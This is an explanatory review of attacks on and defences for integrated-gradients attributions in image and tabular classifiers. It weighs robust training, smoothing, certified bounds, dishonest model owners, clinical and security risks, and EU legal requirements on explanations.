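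The penalty is computed along the short path from x to x̃, but a user sees an attribution computed from a black image or some other fixed baseline. The penalty can be small even when that attribution changes a lot. For example, suppose the penalty is applied to the score max(x₁, x₂). Moving from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) gives attributions of (−0.005, 0.005) along the short path, so the penalty is only 0.01, but the attribution from the baseline (0, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The penalty therefore mainly discourages steep slopes near the training images, and only experiments can show how much that helps.

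Chen and colleagues ran the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues directly on each trained network, so the attacker knew the defended network's weights. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and the top-k intersection after the attack.

| Data | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: adversarial training | Accuracy: IG-SUM-NORM | Top-k: ordinary training | Top-k: adversarial training | Top-k: IG-SUM-NORM |
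|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 47% | 63% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 39% | 46% | 72% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 54% | 69% | 74% |
| Flowers | 86.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% | 8% | 56% | 66% |

Adversarial training alone produced most of the improvement on the flower dataset, while the attribution penalty produced most of it on Fashion-MNIST, with almost no further loss of accuracy. The flower test set has only 136 images, so the drop in accuracy from 86.8% to 82.4% means that six more images were misclassified.

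These results may be too favourable to the defence. The attack settings that Chen and colleagues list don't include a softplus surrogate, and without one, automatic differentiation gives an attacker the wrong derivatives for a ReLU network. The training also worked less well than intended. On MNIST it typically ended with a loss of about 1 and a penalty of 10 to 20, and it became unstable as networks got deeper. The researchers suspected that the second derivatives were the cause.

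### Comparing directions instead of distances

Researchers often judge these defences by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly. Wang and Kong, in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall’s Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, looked for a smooth substitute and argued that the distance between explanations is a poor one.

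Suppose the original attribution is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2). Doubling it to (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) changes it by 0.9 in total but preserves the ranking. Changing it to (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) moves it by only 0.2 but swaps the top two features. A penalty on distance would be larger for the first change. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two attributions, so it is 1 for the doubled version and about 0.97 for the swapped one. Wang and Kong proved that, under certain assumptions, a higher cosine similarity means a higher Kendall correlation on average. In individual cases, small attributions can still change order with almost no effect on the angle.

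Their integrated gradients regulariser (IGR) adds the angle to the training objective:

minimise the average of L + λ · (1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x̃)))

A small angle doesn't protect the label, because the attribution can shrink without changing direction, and by completeness the score then falls. Wang and Kong therefore chose L from existing adversarial training methods. To save time, they also reused the altered images x̃ that those methods generate to attack the prediction. The direction that most damages an explanation can be perpendicular to the one that most damages the prediction, so the network may never train on the perturbations an explanation attacker would choose.

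Each defended network was tested with a 200-step top-k attack. In the table, TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for x and x̃. ART aligns the network's gradients with the image, and SSR penalises curvature.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32% | 43% | 47% |
| ART | 30% | 32% | 70% |
| SSR | 39% | 60% | 71% |
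| IG-SUM-NORM | 42% | 57% | 79% |
| TRADES | 36% | 57% | 78% |
| TRADES + IGR | 56% | 81% | 80% |

Adding IGR to TRADES raised the share of top features kept under attack by about 20 percentage points on MNIST and 24 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 2 on CIFAR-10, where TRADES alone was already about as good as the specialised defences. The CIFAR-10 figures look better than they are, because a random ranking would keep 33% of the top features there, compared with 13% on the other two datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, ART left the explanations easier to attack than ordinary training did.

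Results with other forms of adversarial training were mixed. Wang and Kong state that IGR improved on each of its counterparts, but their figures include two small declines, one of them from 34.4% to 33.4% on MNIST. Adding IGR to TRADES left accuracy the same or slightly higher, but adding it to standard adversarial training reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 89.8% to 81.0%. The top-k figures are averages over five attacks per image, whereas a real attacker would keep the most damaging of the five.

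### Smoother networks

The curvature theorem suggests reducing the curvature of the network's contours as another defence, since that curvature limits how fast a heat map can change. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed keeping the ReLU network for predictions and computing the explanation on a copy that uses softplus instead.

For max(x₁, x₂), moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) shifts 100 percentage points of IG credit on the original function, but only 3 on the smoothed copy with β = 10. Smoothing matters much less when one feature is clearly larger. At (1, 0.2), x₁ still gets about 98% of the credit on the copy. This protection doesn't rely on secrecy, because the limit on curvature applies to every perturbation, including those designed using the copy.

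The drawback of smoothing is that the explanation describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction, and heavy smoothing can make the two networks very different. Mehrpanah and colleagues add that the benefit is unclear for vision transformers, whose activations are already smooth.

Developers can instead penalise curvature during training. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using a ten-class set of photographs. An explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long as training with a larger learning rate. The larger learning rate achieved competitive accuracy and made attributions more robust. They studied explanations based on the gradient at the input and on attention weights, so any benefit for IG is an extrapolation.

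### Averaging several explanations

Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the heat maps of several explanation methods, because attacks on one method transferred poorly to others. If an attack changes only one of five equally weighted maps, the average changes a fifth as much.

That reasoning assumes the attacker doesn't know about the averaging. An attacker who knows can target the average directly, since its derivative is the average of the separate derivatives. This takes more computation, and the attacker has to find a perturbation that moves several maps in the same direction. Such a perturbation is easy to find when the methods share a weakness. For max(x₁, x₂), moving from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) swaps the two inputs' attributions under the plain gradient, gradient × input and IG, so averaging the three would not help.

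### A path that follows the data

In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) kept the path method but replaced the straight line. They argued that the line makes IG easier to attack because so many of the points on it are off-distribution.

They first trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Moving gradually from one code to another produces a series of fairly realistic images. If g(z) is the image that the autoencoder produces from code z, a route z(t) through the codes has the length

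∫₀¹ ‖d/dt g(z(t))‖ dt

which measures the total change in the image along the way. Manifold Integrated Gradients (MIG) uses the shortest route from the baseline's code to the input's code, then applies the usual path formula to the resulting images. Completeness still holds between the two ends of the path. Those ends are reconstructions, however, so the attributions explain the score of the reconstructed image. Zaher and colleagues dealt with this by training their classifiers on reconstructions too, which means that a hospital couldn't simply add their system to an existing classifier.

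The robustness test used images altered so that their IG heat maps resembled those of different images, and applied other explanation methods to the same altered images. The table gives the structural similarity between each method's maps before and after the attack, where 1 means identical. Smooth IG averages IG over noisy copies of the image.

| Images | Network | IG | Smooth IG | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
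| Pets | VGG-16 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Pets | ResNet18 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Pets | InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Flowers | VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Flowers | ResNet18 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Flowers | InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

MIG's maps changed least, but the attack was aimed at IG. The experiment therefore measures how well an attack on IG transfers to other methods. Such transfer is often poor, and even Smooth IG did much better than IG. An attacker who knew about MIG could look for perturbations that change the autoencoder's code, and so the whole path. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their method.

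Explanations need to be good as well as stable. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared MIG with other methods by adding and removing pixels in order of importance and tracking the network's confidence. On pet photographs, MIG scored slightly below ordinary IG with all three networks, for example 0.50 against 0.53 on VGG16. On ImageNet, the two scored about the same.

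### The stability variants of 2026

Myana and colleagues designed entropy-regularised integrated gradients (ERIG) specifically for stability. At each step k along the path, the score changes by some amount ΔFₖ, and ERIG divides this change among the features:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢ · ΔFₖ, with wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the slope for feature i at that step. The weights wᵢ sum to 1, so completeness holds. A larger temperature τ makes the weights more equal. Myana and colleagues usually set τ to 3. For networks whose gradients change at a limited rate, they proved an approximate bound on the effect of a small perturbation. The part of the bound that comes from changes in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

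Their main experiments used random noise, but in an appendix they attacked ERIG directly, using softplus surrogates for the ReLU networks and the same limit on each pixel. The table compares ERIG's relative changes with IG's under the same attack.

| Network | IG: attack | ERIG: noise | ERIG: attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 117 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 65 | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 41 | 2.2 | 11.1 |
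| ViT-Base | 52 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 | 66 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| DeiT3 | 78 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

On EfficientNet, the attack changed ERIG's attributions 11 times as much as noise did, so testing with noise alone would have made ERIG look more stable than it is. On ResNet101 and ViT-Base, noise changed the attributions slightly more than the attack did, which suggests that the attack missed the worst perturbations. ERIG was still far more stable than IG on every network.

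Part of that stability comes from spreading credit evenly. On max(x₁, x₂) with τ = 3, ERIG gives (0.58, 0.42) at (1, 0.99) and (0.42, 0.58) at (0.99, 1). The relative change is less than a quarter of IG's, but the ranking still reverses, as it does with IG. At (1, 0.99), x₂ has no effect on the score anywhere along the path, yet ERIG gives it 42% of the credit. This violates the axiom that such features should get none.

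In Myana and colleagues' other tests, ERIG ranked pixels about as well as the best alternatives and located objects better than IG, so its maps are informative on unaltered images. The attack results don't include a top-k intersection or a rank correlation, which would show how much the attacks change the pixel ranking.

Making explanations more stable isn't always an improvement. If a network responds differently to two similar images, an explanation that stays the same for both fails to show that difference. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so they can reveal a weakness of the network instead of the explanation method. The paper proposes a new definition of similar inputs and uses a generative network to produce them.

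Spectral IG, developed by Kim and colleagues, changes the path from the baseline to the image. It decomposes the difference between the two by singular value decomposition and adds the largest components first, so that broad shapes appear before fine texture. On ImageNet with ResNet18, it scored 0.34 in the pixel test, compared with 0.16 for IG, and took about 16% longer to compute.

The paper describes the method's heat maps as less noisy, meaning that they have fewer stray speckles. Its main experiments measure faithfulness and localisation, without attacking the method or adding random noise to the input. The order of the components depends smoothly on the image, so a tiny perturbation shouldn't reorder the path abruptly, whereas it can with Guided IG. The gradients along the path can still jump, though.

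### An upper bound on the change

A failed attack doesn't prove that an explanation is robust, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. In *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023), Wang and Kong tried to bound how much any perturbation within ε could change the attributions.

Let H be the table of all the derivatives ∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ at the input. If the attribution changes in proportion to the perturbation, then IG(x + δ) − IG(x) = Hδ. The largest singular value of H, written ξ, is the greatest factor by which H can lengthen a vector. For any perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε, therefore,

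‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖ ≤ ξ · ε

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), each attribution has a derivative of 0.75 with respect to its own feature and 0.25 with respect to the other. The matrix of these derivatives, H, keeps the length of (1, 1) the same and halves the length of (1, −1), so ξ = 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.1. The perturbation that reaches this bound raises both features equally, so they still receive equal credit.

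Wang and Kong also convert the bound into an angle, arcsin(ξε/‖IG(x)‖), which is 8.1° here, but a perturbation of this size can turn the attribution by at most about 4°.

Requiring the attacker to keep the label doesn't lower the bound, because under the linear approximation δ and −δ change the attribution by the same amount, and at least one of them leaves the original class ahead of its closest rival. When ε limits the change to each feature separately, finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable, so Wang and Kong use the looser bound ε · √(Σ|Pᵢⱼ|), where P = HHᵀ.

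The bound depends on the assumption that the attribution changes linearly within ε. For max(x₁, x₂), H at (1, 0.99) gives ξ = 1, so the bound is 0.014 for a perturbation as long as the step to (0.99, 1). That step actually changes the attribution by 1.41, 100 times as much. Wang and Kong replaced ReLU with softplus, which removes such jumps but doesn't make the attribution linear.

In tests on six kinds of robustly trained network and three datasets, the top-k attack never exceeded the bound when the perturbation of each feature was limited. The average bound was 1.4 to 4.8 times the average change the attack achieved. With a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 10.6. The Euclidean test used a standard attack on the prediction rather than the explanation, which may account for part of the gap.

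In some of the Euclidean tests, up to 6.2% of attacked attributions fell outside the bound. Wang and Kong then multiplied the bound by a correction factor, found by measuring the true change at the perturbation that is worst under the linear approximation. No attack exceeded the corrected bound. But measuring one point can't rule out a larger change at another, so the corrected bound is a well-tested estimate rather than a guarantee. H is also very large for large images. The researchers later described the method as approximate and its assumptions as strict.

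### Certificates for averaged explanations

That criticism comes from Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, where they tried to prove a bound for any network, including those with ReLU kinks. They replace the attribution with h(x), its average over all points within a distance r of the input. For two nearby inputs, these regions are two overlapping balls. Points in the overlap contribute equally to both averages, so only the rest can make them differ. If M is the greatest possible length of an attribution, and q is the volume that lies in exactly one of the balls divided by the volume of a single ball, then h changes by at most Mq. From this they derive

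cos(h(x), h(x + δ)) ≥ ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + M²q²)

This last step overstates the guarantee because its formula describes a change at right angles to h(x), which isn't the change that turns h(x) furthest. If h(x) has length 1 and can change by 0.5, a change at right angles turns it by 26.6°, but one in a slightly different direction turns it by 30°. The formula also gives a positive similarity when the balls don't overlap, even though the two averages then have no points in common and could be opposites. The arcsine formula from the 2023 paper is correct, and it gives a certificate of √(1 − M²q²/‖h(x)‖²) if Mq is less than ‖h(x)‖.

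The corrected certificate covers only small perturbations. Because ‖h(x)‖ can't exceed M, the balls must share more than half their volume. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, r must then be at least 41ε, and the averaging typically alters each value by at least 0.74ε. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Covering it would require noise that alters each value by about 1.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The certificate therefore can't cover the strongest perturbations allowed in the CIFAR-10 tests of IGR.

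In practice, the averaging helped an ordinary network a little, raising the top-k intersection under attack from 47% to 53%. It lowered the intersection by 3 percentage points for networks trained with IG-NORM or TRADES.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels instead of an angle. The method makes each heat map sparse and then treats it as a segmentation problem, with each pixel assigned to a category such as important or unimportant. By repeating this on many noisy copies of the image, it can guarantee that a pixel's category will not change under any perturbation up to a certain Euclidean length. It works with any attribution method, and the paper evaluates 12 of them on five ImageNet models. A doctor can interpret this guarantee more easily than an angle, and it holds even if the attacker knows about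 the defence. However, it applies to the smoothed, sparse map, not to the original IG attributions.

### When the owner is the attacker

The certificates don't protect against a dishonest owner, who trains the network and may also supply the baseline, the autoencoder or the explanation software, because they only limit how far an explanation can move and don't show that it was true in the first place. A falsified model could even do better than an honest one on robustness tests. The altered networks whose explanations showed a "42" for every image would probably do well in a top-k test, since a small perturbation would leave the 42 unchanged.

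The other defences work little better. An owner can hide a triangular bump between the baseline and the input, and the bump's area determines how much credit shifts. Computing the explanation on a softplus copy of the network rounds the bump's corners but barely changes its area. Averaging several explanation methods fails if one altered network fools them all, as the one built by Anders and colleagues did. A path that follows the data doesn't help if the straight path already follows it. MIG still multiplies each feature's slope by that feature's movement, and an owner can change those slopes without changing the score anywhere on the data.

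A more promising defence, which Anders and colleagues proposed for the methods they studied, is to remove the part of the gradient that points away from the data. In their loan example, real applicants can differ only in gender and income, with tax changing by 0.4 for each unit of income. Keeping only the part of the altered model's gradient that lies along these directions gives weights of about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for gender, income and tax, the same as for the original model. For the man with an income of 0.5, gender again accounts for 95% of the score.

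This works only if the auditor knows the permitted directions very precisely. If they estimate the tax rate as 41% instead of 40%, the same calculation gives weights of about (0.9, −8.5, −3.5), and gender's share of the total attribution size falls to 15%. For photographs, nobody has an exact rule like the tax rate, so the auditor would have to learn the directions from data that the owner may have supplied.

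## What do these attacks mean for safety-critical use?

Whether an explanation attack is a practical threat depends on who can change the input, the model or the explanation software, and on what they would gain. The answers are very different for a hospital, a security team and a regulator.

### A clinician checking a diagnosis

To alter an IG heat map, an outsider has to change the scan after the scanner produces it and before the network processes it. An optimisation attack also requires the network's weights and the baseline, so the attacker is probably an insider, or an intruder with access to both the image archive and the vendor's software. An attack that changes the heat map but leaves the diagnosis correct might lead a doctor to take a biopsy from the wrong place, but few people would profit from that. Someone with money at stake, for example in an insurance claim, would gain more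 from a wrong diagnosis with a heat map that looks right.

The vendor is better placed, because it controls the network, the baseline and the software, and it benefits from heat maps that look medically sensible. This can lead to misleading explanations without any bad intent. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a Shanghai hospital deployed in December 2022. A network recommends an insulin dose, and a separate method related to SHAP lists the ten most important reasons. Engineers built medical knowledge into the explanation method as constraints, and revised them until three specialists agreed that the explanations matched medical common sense. The constraints act on the explanation, not on the network that chooses the dose. If the network relied on something medically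 absurd, the constraints could remove it from the list, and the doctor would lose a warning.

The evidence for attacks on medical explanations comes from experiments, such as those on a skin lesion classifier and a small breast cancer network, not from incidents in hospitals. The lack of known incidents is only mildly reassuring, since nobody would have a reason to investigate an attack that left the diagnosis correct. Random noise can also scramble a heat map, and for most hospitals this is probably the more pressing problem.

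### An analyst triaging security alerts

In security, an attacker who sends a phishing link or hostile traffic can change that input without breaking into any system, as long as the attack still works. Attackers seldom know the model or the explanation method, though, and they would rather raise no alert. If they can't avoid one, an explanation that points to harmless features might lead the analyst to review the alert last. In Rajhans and Khawarey's experiment on phishing links, SHAP values shifted while accuracy hardly changed. This makes such an attack plausible, but the experiment did not measure analysts' decisions.

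An attacker who can add examples to the training data can also insert pictures that contain a small pattern, the trigger, so that the trained network gives a false label whenever the trigger appears. *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) studies this attack on images. The attacker needs no access to the network or the training process. In one example, a trigger in the top right corner changes the label of a tree to "forest". When the trigger is in the bottom right corner, the label is "tree", but IG, Guided IG and two other path methods still assign importance to the trigger. An analyst who used these methods' maps to look for triggers would flag a harmless one, and attackers could plant such decoys on purpose.

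Kumari and colleagues treat this credit as an error because the label is correct, but the moved trigger may still raise or lower the score for "tree" without changing the label. If it does, IG is right to credit it. Covering the trigger and recomputing the score would test this. Like the phishing study, this was a laboratory experiment, and it provides little evidence of how often real attackers try to mislead analysts through explanations.

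### An auditor looking for a forbidden feature

An auditor checking whether a bank's model uses gender has to consider the bank a possible attacker. The bank has full access to the weights, data and software, and deceiving the auditor would let it keep using a model that discriminates. Attributions are least trustworthy in this use of the three.

The bank may not even have to alter the model. Baniecki and Biecek's list of attacks includes biased sampling, in which the attacker picks the data used to compute the explanation. Auditors can measure a feature's overall importance by averaging the sizes of its attributions over many people. If women are coded as 0 and the baseline is zero, gender has an attribution of 0 for every woman and, say, 0.9 for every man. Its average importance is 0.45 in a sample of 50 women and 50 men, but 0.09 in a sample of 90 women and 10 men, although the model and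 every individual attribution are the same.

Researchers have used public datasets and invented companies to demonstrate attacks on audits. Baniecki and Biecek call the threat real for systems that help judges decide on bail, but this is a judgement about what could happen rather than a report of an actual case. People outside the company would find it hard to discover a successful deception of this kind.

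### Is a changed explanation a wrong one?

Researchers disagree about what has gone wrong when an attack changes the heat map but not the label. Some blame the explanation method, arguing that similar inputs with the same prediction should get similar explanations. Others, including Ghorbani and colleagues, blame the network, because its local behaviour changed. According to Baniecki and Biecek, whether to repair explanation methods or models is still debated.

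The function max(x₁, x₂) is a good test of the second view. At (1, 0.99), a tiny change in x₁ changes the score and a tiny change in x₂ does not. At (0.99, 1), the reverse is true. IG's attribution correctly reflects this when it jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). But many users want to know what the score would be without a feature. At (1, 0.99), the score is 0.99 without x₁ and 1 without x₂, so removing either feature alone changes it by at most 0.01. SHAP, which is based on such removals, gives (0.505, 0.495) at the first input and (0.495, 0.505) at the second. These attributions also satisfy completeness, and each moves by only 0.01. The large jump therefore comes from IG's use of slopes, not from a fault in the model.

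The first view fails on a different network, whose score equals x₁ when x₃ is above 0.5 and x₂ otherwise. The inputs (1, 1, 0.51) and (1, 1, 0.49) are almost identical, and both have a score of 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 0 at the first input but has no effect at the second, and the reverse is true of x₂. Any explanation that treats these inputs alike is therefore wrong about at least one of them. If this behaviour is alarming, the network needs repair.

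Crabbé and van der Schaar have a stronger case because they consider exact symmetries, where the network gives every input and its transformed copy the same score. For example, swapping the features of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) never changes the score, so the attributions should swap too. Even then, whether they do depends on the baseline, and Crabbé and van der Schaar's guarantees for attribution methods hold only for certain baselines.

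| Baseline | Attribution at (1.2, 0.8) | Attribution at (0.8, 1.2) | Equivariance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) | (−0.2, 1.2) | 0.54 |

The last column gives Crabbé and van der Schaar's measure at (1.2, 0.8). The measure is the cosine similarity between the explanation of the transformed input and the transformed explanation of the original input, averaged over all the symmetries. The two symmetries here are swapping the features and leaving them unchanged. The score in the second row is low because the baseline changes when the features are swapped. Anyone who knows a symmetry of a network can run this test.

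Robustness alone can't show that an explanation is good. A method that highlights the top left corner of every image has a top-k intersection of 100% under any attack, but it is useless to a doctor. Requiring completeness as well doesn't solve this. A method that divides F(x) − F(x′) equally among all the features is complete, and an attacker who keeps the score fixed can't change its attributions, but they don't show which features mattered.

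Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that both methods fail. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation's pattern changes. If the pattern stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. As Baniecki and Biecek note, Adebayo and colleagues also showed that judging heat maps by eye can favour methods that merely look convincing.

### How people respond to misleading explanations

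Doctors often follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, the experiment tested responses to false labels rather than false heat maps.

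Genuine explanations have had much smaller effects on accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, reports on 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised this to 88.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

Two studies of melanoma diagnosis disagree on whether explanations improve clinicians' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations produced no significant further improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. False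 explanations could still have larger effects, because a map that highlights something other than what a doctor already sees may be more likely to change the decision than one that confirms it.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier experiments that gave people deliberately wrong explanations. In one, wrong explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help, especially if they weren't experts. In another, on architectural styles, people who had received wrong explanations also did worse later without the AI. A false explanation may therefore leave people with a false belief about the subject itself.

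Baer and colleagues then varied how wrong the explanation was. They showed 200 people graphs of invented measurements over time, which a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The researchers had designed the AI, so they knew which stretch of each graph determined its decision. The explanation highlighted a stretch that overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds in which they learned the AI's answers, participants predicted its decisions on 20 new graphs.

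People shown explanations that were 70% or 55% correct predicted less accurately than those shown fully correct ones. The 55% group did no worse than the 70% group, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less correct explanations mostly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

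These percentages aren't equivalent to top-k intersections. An attacker can choose where the wrong part of a heat map goes, so an attacked map that keeps 70% of its top features could mislead people more than a 70% overlap did here.

Asking users for their opinion is unlikely to reveal a false explanation. Participants' own ratings were related to their prediction performance only when the explanations were fully correct. In the insulin study by He and colleagues, senior doctors became more confident with the system's help, but their accuracy hardly changed.

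None of these experiments tested a heat map altered by an attack on IG. *When AI Persuades* (2026) studies persuasive text explanations and measures an attack's success by how much people trust wrong answers. A similar experiment with attacked heat maps would reveal more about the risk to patients than another measurement of top-k intersection.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of high-risk AI systems and the deployers who use them. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be correct and, where applicable, describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. *Article 14* requires providers to enable human overseers to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the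 available interpretation tools, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Neither article prescribes a method of explanation or a way to test one.

Article 15 requires resistance to manipulation but doesn't mention explanations. It describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which doesn't fit an attack that leaves the label correct. A broader clause requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This might cover explanation attacks if a heat map counts as an output. It doesn't seem to cover a provider who falsifies its own explanations, since the provider is not a third party.

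These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Technical standards could fill in what the articles leave out, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

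*Article 86* gives people affected by a decision the right to ask deployers of most Annex III systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it is unclear which systems the article now covers, because the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

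Data protection law is already stricter about whether explanations are truthful. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand how their data affected the result. A falsified attribution would not meet this requirement.

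Even a correct attribution may not be enough, because the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result, which IG doesn't show. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), someone with x = 2 gets an attribution of 1, but reducing x to 1 would not have changed the output. Under the same ruling, companies that want to keep their models secret must give the information they regard as protected to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

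### Checks, and what each one misses

An attack on the input requires altering the file. A hospital can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each scan as it leaves the scanner and compare it with the fingerprint of the file that reaches the network. This detects a change of any size, but not one made inside the scanner, and it doesn't protect against a vendor who controls the model.

Fixing and publishing the baseline in advance stops an operator from trying many baselines and reporting the most flattering result. The operator should also publish the path, the number of steps and whether the attribution explains a raw score or a probability. If the software generates a new baseline for each patient, the operator should fix the generator in advance too. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for a medical baseline: the network's score for the disease should be near zero, the image should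 be realistic, and it should be close to the patient's own scan. Even the misleading baseline that removes a lesion but keeps a hospital's printed marker can meet all three conditions.

Publishing the baseline early also helps an owner who wants to alter the model along the path. An auditor can reduce this risk by obtaining a fixed copy of the model before choosing further baselines.

Repeating the explanation with several baselines shows how much it depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, the features are two measurements that are always both low or both high in real data. The table compares the original network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the altered version, in which a triangular bump moves all the credit to x₁. Both are evaluated at the input (1, 1).

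| Test | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| IG with baseline (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| IG with baseline (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| IG with baseline (0.75, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Score after setting x₁ to 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Score after setting x₂ to 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first two baselines give the same false explanation because both paths cross the whole altered region. The third exposes it because its path starts beyond that region. But the score at that baseline, (0.75, 0.75), is 0.5, so an auditor who followed the usual advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero wouldn't have tried it. Getting different attributions from different baselines also doesn't prove tampering, since an unaltered network's attributions depend on the baseline too.

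A tester can also remove the features that received the most credit and see whether the score falls. If it falls no further than it does after removing the same number of random features, the tester has reason to doubt the explanation. On the altered network, however, this test supports the false attribution. Removing x₁ lowers the score from 1 to −2, and removing x₂ raises it to 2. An input with one measurement removed no longer resembles real data, and the owner can make the network output anything on such inputs.

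The feature-removal test can also make a correct attribution look wrong. At (1, 0.99), IG gives x₁ all the credit for max(x₁, x₂), but removing x₁ lowers the score by only 0.01 because x₂ becomes the maximum. Baer and colleagues add that the results depend on how the tester alters the features, and that different versions of the test can give contradictory results. Some researchers retrain the network on data without the removed features, which avoids unfamiliar inputs but tests a different network from the one in use.

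An auditor can check whether a model uses a forbidden feature by changing that feature directly and seeing whether the output changes, without relying on attributions. In the loan example by Anders and colleagues, huge attributions for income and tax obscured the altered model's use of gender. But changing an applicant from a woman to a man, with income and tax unchanged, still raises the score by 1.8, the same as in the original model. The Court of Justice suggested giving people similar information.

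An auditor who changes only the gender in a record won't detect discrimination through other features, such as an occupation in which most workers are women. The model's owner could also train it to recognise the auditor's artificial records and treat them fairly. Comparing decisions about real women and men with similar finances avoids the second problem, as long as the auditor, not the owner, chooses the records.
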